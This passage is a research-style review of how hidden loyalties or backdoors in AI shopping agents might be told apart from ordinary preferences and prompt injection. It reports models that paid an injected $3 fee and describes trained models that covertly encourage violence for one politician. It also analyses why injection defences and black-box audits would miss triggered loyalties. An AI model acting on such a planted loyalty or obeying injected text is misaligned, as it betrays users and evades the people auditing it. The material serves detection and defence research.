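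Parikh suspects that models pick up brand preferences from the other AI models that developers use to judge which of two answers is better. GPT-4o was the judge for one of the three models, and preference training moved that model's choices about 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from a single model, and Parikh had to query a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging.

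Khan and colleagues tried another way to explain models' preferences. They counted how often news outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts did not explain which outlets the models favoured either. Fox News, for example, appeared often but ranked low. They also found that two models built on the same Llama base, but trained differently afterwards, had markedly different preferences.

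So a search of the training data can find little or no trace of an ordinary preference. Finding nothing doesn't make tampering more likely, though it doesn't rule it out.

### What a badge is worth in money

How often a badge wins is a poor measure of its strength. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, proposed a better one. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price is the sentence's "price-equivalent":

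$$PE = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

where $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction $g$ more. The researchers varied which product had the sentence and which came first, and ran 113,472 trials across seven models, several of them now old.

On GPT-4o, a claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. Yet at equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with either claim at least 95% of the time. Six of the conditions tested reached that win rate, though their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Judged by win rates alone, the six would have seemed about equally powerful.

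The table gives the values for three sentences on headphones. The first column shows how often each model picked the more expensive of two identical products when the price gap was 10% and neither had an added sentence.

| Model | Picked the dearer product | Best-seller claim | "Recommended by audio experts" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
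| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% |

(In the last column, the other product said that 1 in 10 buyers returns it, which is the same fact.)

The price-equivalent of an expert's recommendation was 12 times as high for GPT-4o as for Claude Sonnet. In the simplest analysis, this figure is the recommendation's effect on a model's choices divided by the model's sensitivity to price. Nova Micro's figure is very high, but the model responds little to price and picks the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time. Claude Sonnet favoured the recommended product when prices were equal, and its figure is low because it reacts strongly to price. Comparing models therefore requires the first column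 too.

The percentages are also approximate. Rewording the instructions changed the larger values by up to about 8 points, and results varied considerably between pairs of products. The order of the sentences from weak to strong was more consistent, though not perfectly.

Context mattered here, as it did for medical journals. When GPT-4o chose among coffee machines, a recommendation from experts in a relevant field was worth about 22%, compared with about 2% for the same sentence with "audio experts".

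### The same hostile page and 26 models

Models differ just as widely in how they handle text written to deceive them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Zscaler had discovered two live prompt injection campaigns. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and sent it to the fake software documentation from one of the campaigns. In hidden text on the page, the attackers told agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The test ran in a sandbox, with no real money at risk and no spending limit.

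Zscaler ran the agent with 26 models, using the same page, tools and instructions each time. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with these four. An investigator who picked two of the 26 at random would have a 27% chance of getting one that paid and one that didn't. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so a few of the results might change on a second run.

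The second campaign's site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake as genuine when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. No model accepted the fake when the real site was also present.

Chu and Hou's tests with invented clinical evidence show that a change in wording can help a brand with one untampered model and hurt it with another. When they made the claims more aggressive, the unknown brand's success rate rose from 69% to 93% on GPT-4o mini and fell from 55% to 9% on Claude Sonnet.

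With enough questions, it may be possible to tell almost any two models apart by which tools they choose. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The researchers put each model in 20 situations with several equivalent tools, 50 times each, and compared the distributions of their choices. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and gave no false positives when it compared a model with itself.

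If an investigator compares a suspect agent with a different model, even one from the same family, the two will almost certainly favour different tools, so the difference is not evidence of tampering. A trusted copy of the same model is a much better reference, but even then a difference shows only that something has changed. Legitimate fine-tuning would also change a model's choices, and the test gave a false alarm in 7% of cases when the provider had only added its own instructions to the prompt.

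A strong reaction to a badge is weak evidence of a backdoor, because untampered models can react strongly too. Suppose 4 in 26 untampered models react strongly to a certain page. Even if a tampered model always did, seeing the reaction would multiply the odds of tampering by only 6.5. If the odds started at one in a thousand, they would still be below one in a hundred.

### When a preference is still suspicious

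Some preferences can still count as evidence of an implanted loyalty, because such a loyalty could produce patterns that are rare or absent in these studies.

How much an agent's choice costs the customer is better evidence of a hidden loyalty than how often the agent picks the brand. The models in Chu and Hou's tests dropped a famous brand for a slightly better rating. Among the models that reacted clearly to price, no sentence in the headphone tests was worth more than about 22% of the price. The poisoned agents that bought the $690 sneakers and the $10,000 product ignored the customer's budget. If an agent normally responds to prices and still pays double for Brand K, ordinary taste is a poor explanation. But a careful attacker wouldn't ask for so much, because a loyalty that only breaks ties in Brand K's favour would cost the customer almost nothing and still be worth a lot to Brand K.

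A preference that applies mainly to one brand can also be a clue. An untampered agent that favors free returns should favor them from any seller, so it may be a sign of tampering if a free-returns badge is worth 15% to Brand K and only 2% to each of its rivals. Ordinary models also respond to some combinations and not others, but in the clearest cases the parts are related, like a medical journal and a medical paper. Free returns have no such connection to one brand of kettle. This argument needs some caution, because people are good at inventing reasons after the fact, and most of the preferences that Blankenstein and colleagues measured had no obvious explanation either. The argument is stronger if other models, especially an earlier copy of the same model, respond to the badge equally for every brand.

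A model can have a preference that always helps the same company without any known tampering, though this looks more deliberate than a set of unrelated preferences. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, which several companies offered. They compared ten models whose makers sell such services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models without such a connection. The difference in how often the two groups chose the maker's services is a rough measure of favouritism, because it removes the choices that any model would make.

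When the models wrote a single piece of code, six of the ten clearly favoured their maker's side, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When they worked as agents and built a ten-file project, all seven that the researchers could test clearly favoured it, by up to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early choices also tended to persist. If Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up about 90% of its choices in later files that had no technical need for them.

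Catal and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence of intent, because a company's own documentation may be more common in its training data. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other labs' models, but that Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other labs' models did. A developer controls its model's training, so it could have caused a bias towards its own products by accident or on purpose. A bias towards a small kettle company with no connection to the developer would be harder to explain as an accident, particularly if the company is little known and other models don't recommend it.

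Models mostly agree about tools, shopping sites and running shoes, so a favourite that only one model has deserves a closer look. But a shared preference could also have been planted. Poisoned documents on the open web could reach several developers, and a judge model with a planted preference might pass it on to every model it helps to train.

An investigator also has to count the patterns they looked for and did not find. Someone who checks 50 brands against 20 badges makes 1,000 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 of them will look significant by chance. The most striking one may well involve a single small company and a badge that has nothing to do with it. That result is weak evidence until it reappears in new requests, with the brand and badge chosen in advance.

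## Tests that delete content and run the agent again

A removal test runs an agent again with some of its content deleted. Four research groups have built this test, or a variation on it, into software that protects agents from prompt injection while they work. Each program checks what a model would do with part of the input changed, and uses the result to decide whether an action came from the user's request or from the content. The programs stop most injections, but they never compare tampered weights with clean ones, so they can attribute an action caused by a hidden loyalty to a malicious page or to the user's request.

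### Deleting one part at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each part of an agent's input by how much it supports the action the agent is about to take. If $Y$ is the action, $C$ is everything the model is reading and $X$ is one part of it, the score is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the input with that part removed. A score of 0 means that deleting the part changes nothing. A score of 0.69, which is ln 2, means that the action is twice as likely with the part as without it.

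CausalArmor calculates this score for the user's request and for each tool result, then divides it by the length of the action so that long and short actions are comparable. It does so only before actions with consequences, such as sending a message or moving money. It flags a tool result $S$ if

$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request, the bars mark the division by length, and $\tau$ sets how strict the test is. At the default setting of $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. In normal work the request usually explains the action. After a successful injection the request hardly matters, because the planted order would have produced the action anyway.

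When CausalArmor flags a result, a second language model removes the instructions from it. The software also blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading the result, and the agent chooses again. Without the blanking, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, because some agents had already written the false instruction into their plan.

Providers of commercial models rarely release the probabilities needed to calculate the score, so Kim and colleagues use a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a stand-in. They cite earlier research in which such scores agreed closely between models of very different sizes, and in their own tests the method caught nearly all attacks when the stand-in had more than 12 billion parameters. This works for prompt injection because many models react to a planted instruction in much the same way. That reasoning doesn't apply to a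 backdoor, which exists only in the tampered agent's weights and is absent from the stand-in.

### Keeping the facts and removing the commands

Deleting a whole web page also deletes what the user wanted from it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the content instead, so that the agent still gets the information but not the instructions. A language model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and orders into descriptions of the text. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. A stricter setting also removes justifications, such as a claim that the agent must make a payment before it can finish the task.

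AttriGuard then gives the agent the same request, the same record of its earlier actions and the rewritten content, and asks for the next action again. Keeping the earlier actions fixed matters because an agent that started over might act differently for unrelated reasons. If the original tool call reappears in similar form, AttriGuard attributes it to the user and allows it. If not, AttriGuard attributes the call to the content, blocks it, and tells the agent to continue the user's task. When the tool is the same but the details differ, another language model judges whether the two calls match.

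He and colleagues define the "control effect" of the content as the same difference of logarithms that CausalArmor uses, except that they rewrite the content instead of deleting it. They can't calculate it for a commercial model, so they check whether the agent still takes the action after the rewrite.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, combine a change in the content with a change in the request. After a tool returns something, their software can compare four runs:

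| | Original content | Cleaned content |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What the agent is about to do | Does it still do this? |
| A neutral question about the content | What the content is trying to make it do | Does this disappear? |

In the neutral question, the software asks the model whether anything in the content is meant to control it and tells it to copy out any such passages. The software deletes only those passages to make the cleaned version. It raises an alarm if cleaning removes both the agent's proposed action and the action that the neutral question exposed. It also checks for a gradual shift over three steps, since an injection may take effect long after the agent reads it. After an alarm, the agent continues its task using the cleaned content.

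### Removing the user's request

In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rerun the agent with the same content but replace the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. They reason that an agent controlled by a planted order will do the same thing whatever its user asked for. MELON therefore compares the tool calls from both runs. If they are similar enough, it flags the content as the cause of the action and stops the agent.

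MELON keeps a list of every tool call from the neutral runs, because in the real run the agent may finish part of the user's task before it follows the planted instruction. MELON also ignores the agent's written replies, which differ between runs even when the tool calls match. When Zhu and colleagues compared the replies as well, the success rate of one attack rose from 1% to 17%.

But a test that ignores the agent's replies can miss attacks that work through them. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that escaped detection, and in 73% of them the attacker only needed the agent to write something, such as advice to make an expensive purchase. AttriGuard excludes attacks of this kind from its scope. Both tests would therefore miss an assistant that recommends Brand K and leaves the customer to buy it.

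### How well they stop injections

All four groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading content with planted instructions. The table gives each group's own results for one of the models it tested, averaged over several styles of attack.

| Defence | Model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
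|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1% / 0.2% | 80% / 68% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% / 0.5% | 54% / 56% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% / 0% | 58% / 67% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 26.2% / 0% | 78% / 76% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the groups used different attacks and different versions of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also ran the three other defences on GPT-4o under the same conditions as their own, AgentSentry. Attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time against CausalArmor, 4.2% against AttriGuard and 1.0% against MELON. Each of the three interfered with at least 23% of tasks without an attack, compared with 2% for AgentSentry. Researchers may not set up a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the true rates are probably between these figures and those in the table.

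Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can retry. He et al. let a program rewrite its injections up to 200 times in response to each defence. On Gemini, the program got past MELON in 82% of 61 cases and AttriGuard in 6.6%. AgentSentry did worse on long tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

### Tracing an output to a passage

Related methods are used after a model has given a bad answer. They rank passages in the long text the model read by how much each contributed to that answer. Developers can use them to find, for instance, a hidden sentence in a research paper that made an AI reviewer praise the paper.

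The simplest method is to delete one passage at a time, as CausalArmor does, but it fails when either of two passages is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a page shows a free-returns badge twice, and an agent buys Brand K 80% of the time if it sees at least one badge and 20% of the time if it sees none. Deleting just one badge leaves the rate at 80%, so both badges score 0. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging a passage's effect over every combination of the other passages. Each badge would then get half of the 60-point effect. The number of combinations grows so quickly that the full calculation is impractical for long texts, so researchers use approximations.

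*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. It averages only the highest weights in each passage, because most words carry little information, and repeats the calculation on random selections of passages so that two similar passages don't split the attention between them. In one test, 95% of the passages it picked out were planted, and it found 95% of all the planted passages. The best earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80% on both measures and took over 100 seconds per answer, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace.

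These methods assume that planted text caused the agent's behavior, and they search for the passage responsible. If the agent has a backdoor triggered by a badge on a shop's page, an accurate trace will lead to the badge. An investigator who treats the top-ranked passage as the root cause will then blame the shop. If the agent runs on a closed model, Wang and colleagues suggest running the trace on an open one such as Llama 3.1 8B. That model would not have the backdoor, so the trace might rank an unrelated passage first.

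### The same score from a bad page and a bad model

None of the four papers on defences tests a model that someone has tampered with. Zhang and colleagues exclude collusion by the model provider, and He and colleagues state that their attacker cannot modify the weights. In *MELON*, the attacker can change only what tools return. These limits are reasonable for papers about prompt injection, but they mean we have to infer how these tests would behave on a backdoored agent.

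Take an invented example. A suspect agent shops for kettles many times on the same results page. When Brand K's listing has a free-returns badge, the agent buys Brand K in 80% of runs. With the badge deleted and everything else unchanged, it does so in 20%. The badge's score is

$$\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.20 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Both an agent that favors free returns and one trained to buy Brand K when it sees the badge would get this score. More runs would make the 1.39 more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between the two.

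The investigator can tell these two agents apart by running a reference model, one they believe hasn't been tampered with, on the same two pages. The table shows two possible results, which are also invented.

| | With the badge | Without the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect agent | 80% | 20% |
| Reference model, if the page is responsible | 75% | 20% |
| Reference model, if the weights are responsible | 28% | 20% |

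If the reference model goes from 20% to 75%, the badge has nearly the same effect on a model that nobody tampered with, and the suspect's behaviour needs no special explanation. If the reference model only reaches 28%, most of the effect depends on something in the suspect's weights. The quantity that separates the two cases is a difference of differences:

$$D = \big[P_s(\text{badge}) - P_s(\text{no badge})\big] - \big[P_r(\text{badge}) - P_r(\text{no badge})\big]$$

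where $P_s$ is the suspect agent's chance of buying Brand K and $P_r$ is the reference model's. In the first case $D$ is 60 − 55 = 5 percentage points, and in the second it is 60 − 8 = 52.

The comparison here crosses the content with the model's weights. AgentSentry's four runs look similar, but they cross the content with the user's request, and all four use the suspect model's weights.

### What the comparison assumes

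The reference model must be free of the tampering. If poisoned web documents reached both models, both will react to the badge, $D$ will be close to zero, and the investigator will wrongly clear the suspect model.

The two models also have to be alike in every other way that affects shopping. The best comparison is an earlier copy of the suspect model. Another company's model is a poor substitute because untampered models differ widely in how much they value the same badge. Even with an earlier copy, a large $D$ shows only that a change in the weights altered how the agent reacts to the badge. Ordinary fine-tuning could have caused that change. The same question is unresolved for the agents that leaked more data after training on contaminated pages.

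Both models must read exactly the same text, including the system's instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of earlier steps. This is hard to ensure, because an agent that makes a different first search will get a different page. AttriGuard's method of keeping the earlier actions fixed would help, but it would hide any effect the loyalty had on those actions, such as leaving a rival's page unopened.

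The result can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the badge raises the suspect's rate of buying Brand K from 40% to 80% and the reference model's from 5% to 10%. Both rates double, so the difference between the two logarithmic scores is zero, but $D$ is 35 percentage points. Neither scale is always right, so an investigator should report all four rates. In this example, they would also show that the suspect buys Brand K far more often than the reference model even without the badge.

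One rerun is not enough if the agent's choices vary. An agent that buys Brand K 20% of the time, with or without a badge, will fail to repeat a purchase in 80% of single reruns, and an investigator could wrongly attribute this to deleting the badge. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions of the invented example, the margin of error on $D$ is about 16 points either way, which is small enough to tell 5 points from 52. A loyalty that shifted purchases by only 10 points would take roughly 270 runs per condition to begin to stand out from chance. MELON, AttriGuard and AgentSentry normally rerun the agent once per condition, at settings that remove most of the randomness. A single rerun suits a defence that has to act within seconds, but it gives only a yes or no, so there are no rates to compare.

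### When the trigger is a plain fact

An investigator who deletes the badge may wrongly blame the page. The defences that clean content can lead to the opposite mistake of treating a purchase caused by the tampering as the user's own wish. The following is inferred from how the defences work, since the papers that propose them did not test it.

Suppose the badge reads "Free returns within 30 days". It contains no instruction or argument and isn't addressed to anyone, so AttriGuard has almost nothing to rewrite. In the rerun, the agent reads the same fact, which triggers the backdoor again, and it still buys Brand K. Because the agent makes the same purchase, AttriGuard attributes it to the user and allows it.

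He and colleagues go further and instruct their judging model that any action the rerun also produced is "BENIGN by definition". This rule is sensible if the agent is honest and only the content is suspect, but it fails if the agent is disloyal, because the same disloyal agent does the rerun.

The other defences would reach much the same result by different routes.

| Defence | What it changes in the rerun | Likely result for a purchase that the badge triggers |
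|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Turns commands into statements | The purchase reappears, so it counts as the user's wish |
| AgentSentry | Deletes only passages that try to control the agent | There is nothing to delete, so there is no alarm |
| MELON | Replaces the request with a neutral task | The agent summarises the page and buys nothing, so there is no alarm |
| CausalArmor | Deletes whole tool results and scores them on another model | Depends on how the software divides the page |

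CausalArmor's stand-in model is untampered, so suppose it behaves like the reference model, which buys Brand K in 28% of runs with the badge and 20% without it. Suppose also that it would buy Brand K only 1% of the time if nobody had asked for a kettle. If CausalArmor treats the badge as a separate part of the input, the badge scores ln(28/20), about 0.34, and the user's request scores ln(28/1), about 3.3. The request scores much higher, so CausalArmor lets the purchase go ahead.

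But Kim and colleagues treat each tool result as a single part, which here means the whole page of listings. Without that page, the model could hardly guess the product's ID. If its chance of naming the right product fell to 0.01%, the page would score about 7.9 and CausalArmor would flag it. It would flag an honest purchase for the same reason, so the alarm is no evidence of a backdoor either. (Dividing by length changes none of these comparisons, because the action is the same in each.)

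AttriGuard could make either mistake with the same agent, depending on the exact form of the trigger. If the backdoor responds to the idea of free returns, rewriting the badge will leave the trigger in place. If it responds to particular wording or a code-like format, the rewriting may accidentally destroy the trigger. The agent would then no longer make the purchase, and AttriGuard would attribute the original purchase to the page.

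MELON would also give a different result if the backdoor worked regardless of the user's request. Some of the agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained sent out data after reading a harmless passage. Such an agent might also send the data during MELON's neutral task, which would set off an alarm. An investigator who then read the page would find no instruction on it and should therefore suspect the model.

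All four would miss a trigger in a tool's description. CausalArmor treats tool descriptions as trusted and never deletes them, and AgentSentry does not aim to stop malicious ones. AttriGuard and MELON change or reuse only what tools return. The description would therefore stay in every rerun, and a preference it triggered would look like a constant feature of the agent.

The closest experimental evidence comes from attacks on agents that had not been tampered with. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks to exploit specific weaknesses in AgentSentry, and 19 of them worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19. In the other two, the attacker presented a false message recipient as ordinary information, and the cleaning step left it in because it contained no command. Zhang and colleagues note that their method can't determine whether a plausible value is true.

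Similarly, the attacks that beat AttriGuard all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, and the successful versions had shrunk to a hint that more information was available there. The agent followed the hint in both runs, so the visit counted as part of the user's task. Plain information can therefore pass through the cleaning and still steer an agent. If the agent had a backdoor, the information wouldn't even have to be false or relevant.

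### Does the explanation matter if the action is blocked?

When the investigator blames the page, it is fair to reply that a defence that blocks a bad action for the wrong reason has still protected the customer. The tampered models in Chen and colleagues' experiment obeyed injected instructions that carried a secret marker. An agent with that backdoor would probably obey a marked instruction to send data or money. AttriGuard would rewrite the instruction, detect that the action disappeared and block it, so the backdoor would do no harm on that occasion.

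The drawback is that the company would keep the tampered model and rely on AttriGuard to catch every later attempt. The attacker could still exploit any action that the defence does not check, such as a written recommendation.

The reply doesn't apply when the defence treats the purchase as something the user wanted, because then it blocks nothing. When the trigger is harmless, this is the more likely outcome for AttriGuard, AgentSentry and MELON.

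CausalArmor could fail even after raising an alarm. It prompts its cleaning model to remove instructions and keep facts relevant to the user's request. The free-returns badge would probably stay, because a customer buying a kettle may care about returns. The agent would then choose again from a page that still contained its trigger, and in the invented example it would buy Brand K 80% of the time. In the procedure Kim and colleagues describe, the software carries out this new choice without checking it again.

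### When the customer wants the page to decide

A more basic problem is that shoppers want product pages to influence the agent's choice. An agent that picks a kettle for its free returns, and would have picked another without them, may be doing exactly what its user hoped. Deleting content is therefore not very informative in this kind of task, even when the agent is clean. In the invented example, the untampered model that goes from 20% to 75% scores 1.32, almost as high as the suspect's 1.39.

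The problem also occurs in other settings. MELON raised nine false alarms in 97 ordinary tasks on GPT-4o, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are dangerous in themselves. That is reasonable for a to-do list that anybody can edit, but the argument would make little sense for a customer who wants help comparing kettles.

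He and colleagues make a finer distinction. They exclude cases where the user lets the content determine an action completely, and removed 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests for this and one other reason. They keep cases where the user lets the content determine an action only within limits. In their example, a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would need some further influence, and AttriGuard should catch it.

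A hidden loyalty can affect what an agent does without making it go outside the user's request. A customer who asks for a good kettle under $40 has approved any decent kettle under $40 in advance. If Brand K makes one, an agent secretly loyal to Brand K can always buy it and stay within the request. Only a backdoor that makes the agent do more than the user asked, like the one in *BadAgent*, goes outside it.

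A defense can sometimes separate the evidence a shopper wants from the text that manipulates the agent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user asked for the best-rated hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the hotel reviews contained a planted instruction to recommend Riverside View Hotel. The undefended agent did the research correctly but added the recommendation to its answer. When AgentSentry removed the instruction and kept the ratings and prices, the agent chose the right hotels without mentioning Riverside View. This worked because the manipulation was an instruction, whereas a badge that triggers a backdoor is part of the evidence itself.

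The four-way comparison handles this better than deletion alone because nobody has to decide how much a badge should matter. If a free-returns badge shifts the choices of an untampered copy of the same model by 55 percentage points, subtracting that effect from the badge's effect on the suspect model leaves only the suspect's extra reaction. Without an untampered copy, an investigator can still measure the suspect model's reaction to the badge, but cannot tell how much of it is normal.

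## Auditing a model when the beneficiary is unknown

An investigator without a clean copy of a model can still question the suspect model and watch how it treats different parties. This is called a black-box audit because the auditor can't see the model's weights, only what it writes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger measured how well such audits work. They trained models to favour one politician, whom they call A, then tried to uncover the loyalty under different assumptions about how much the auditor already knew.

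### A loyalty to one politician

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The loyalty is meant to appear when a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A. The model then encourages the user, even towards violence or sabotage. This condition is narrow, but many different conversations can meet it because it isn't a fixed phrase.

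The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user met the condition and the model encouraged them. The rest were contrasting examples in which the model refused, either because the condition was absent or because the user supported a different politician. The researchers also mixed in ordinary chats and penalised the model for answering them differently from the original. The penalty was based on the KL divergence,

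$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ is the original model's probability of writing $v$ as the next token and $Q(v)$ is the trained model's. It is 0 when the two models behave identically. After training it averaged less than 0.006 per token on ordinary chats, so someone who used the model for everyday questions would be very unlikely to notice a change.

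For comparison, the researchers trained a simple backdoor into the 7B model, in which a fixed sentence triggers a fixed line of praise for A. It worked every time after about 900 examples. At around 1,000 examples, the model also praised A in response to 21% of other inputs, and this rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. The loyalty needed the whole training set to reach about 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute this to the complexity of the behaviour, and the misfires suggest that much of the data goes into teaching a model when not to show it.

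### When the loyalty appears and when it stays hidden

The researchers tested the finished models on new conversations, written by a different AI model from those that wrote the training data. Let $f(D)$ be the share of conversations in a set $D$ in which the model shows the loyalty. The three measures are

$$r = f(D^+), \qquad s_c = 1 - f(D_c^-), \qquad s_A = 1 - f(D_A^-)$$

In $D^+$ the user meets the condition and supports A, so $r$ is how often the loyalty appears when it should. In $D_c^-$ the conversation is about A but the condition is absent, and in $D_A^-$ the user is just as extreme but supports someone else. A loyalty that never appears in $D_c^-$ or $D_A^-$ scores 100% on both $s_c$ and $s_A$.

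| Model | Appears when it should ($r$) | Stays hidden without the condition ($s_c$) | Stays hidden for other politicians ($s_A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, no contrasting examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Without the contrasting examples, the model learned something cruder than loyalty to A. It encouraged 39% of extreme users who wanted to act *against* A. It also encouraged supporters of other politicians, mainly those who resembled A: 9 of 17 conversations about one such politician, but none of 11 about a more distant figure. (The 81% is probably a little low. The AI judge that scored the conversations was too quick to see loyalty to other politicians, and after correcting for this the researchers put the figure nearer 87%.)

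If an attacker trained a shopping agent only on purchases of Brand K, the agent might also favour similar brands or react to K when it shouldn't, which would make the tampering easier to notice. The attacker can fix this by adding contrasting examples, which look innocent in the training data because they show a model behaving well.

### What auditors found

Lamerton and Roger ran the same audit five times, each time writing the questions as if the auditor knew a different amount. They used five techniques. The simplest was to ask the model about its loyalty. In two others, they wrote the start of the model's answer, or of its private notes, and let the model finish. In the last two, the model continued a piece of raw text, or wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each cell in the table is based on 150 answers.

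| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have hidden loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus the beneficiary but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the beneficiary | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditing techniques found nothing until the auditor named the beneficiary, A, and little after that. Direct questions did best on the 7B model, working in 5 of 30 attempts once the auditor had named A. In an earlier write-up of the experiment, with 10 attempts per technique, direct questions never worked, which shows how much these low rates depend on the number of attempts.

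Even the low rates somewhat overstate how well a real auditor would do. An AI judge first flagged 106 answers across all the models as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers, who knew what they had planted, threw out 35 of them. Models under this kind of pressure often produce a made-up loyalty that satisfies the questioner. An auditor who didn't know the planted loyalty would have all 106 answers and couldn't rule out the false ones this way.

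Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays the part of a user over many turns, could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the condition and the beneficiary. It then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations with each of the three main models. But the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. The untrained model was bad at refusing harmful requests, and Petri's requests all happened to favour A, so its answers looked loyal even though it had no loyalty to A.

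The same confusion would be worse with a shopping agent, because agents with no hidden loyalty also sometimes buy a Brand K kettle, whereas models rarely encourage political violence.

Auditors may have missed the loyalty partly because it was fragile. It appeared about 70% of the time in the test conversations but less often in conversations that Petri generated as it went. The earlier write-up suggests that the models may have been too small, the training data may have been too poor, or the contrasting examples may have discouraged the loyal behavior too strongly. An attacker with better data might train a loyalty that works in more situations, which would do more harm but give auditors more chances to see it.

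In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had more success with an auditor that didn't know what it was looking for. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had another AI model investigate them. The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. However, it was allowed ten guesses per run, and some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Success averaged 22.2% on the hardest models to audit, which were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing.

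One of the 14 behaviours resembles a triggered loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation rarely exposed this, but a tool that had the model write many messages in the user's place exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model repeatedly invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the condition. An investigator might try something similar with a shopping agent, by having it write search results and checking whether a certain badge and a certain brand repeatedly appear together, though nobody has tested this. Lamerton and Roger's version of the technique, which used far fewer samples, also found nothing until the auditor named A.

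### A suspicious page and no suspect

An investigator may believe that something on a page of kettles sets off a hidden loyalty without knowing whom it benefits. The auditor in the closest position in the experiment knew the condition but not the beneficiary, and found nothing, so questions such as "Whom do you favour when a page offers free returns?" are unlikely to help.

The investigator has the page and can run the agent on it again, whereas Lamerton and Roger's auditor had only a description of the condition. In their experiment the condition was in what the user said, and replaying a page exactly is easier than convincingly playing an extremist user. But nobody has tested how well an audit works when the condition is in a web page.

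The test page must still include the beneficiary for the loyalty to show. An auditor who poses as an angry supporter of a politician the model doesn't favor gets a refusal, and a free-returns badge that triggers loyalty to Brand K would have no effect on a page without Brand K. An auditor who simplifies the page to two or three made-up brands could easily remove the beneficiary.

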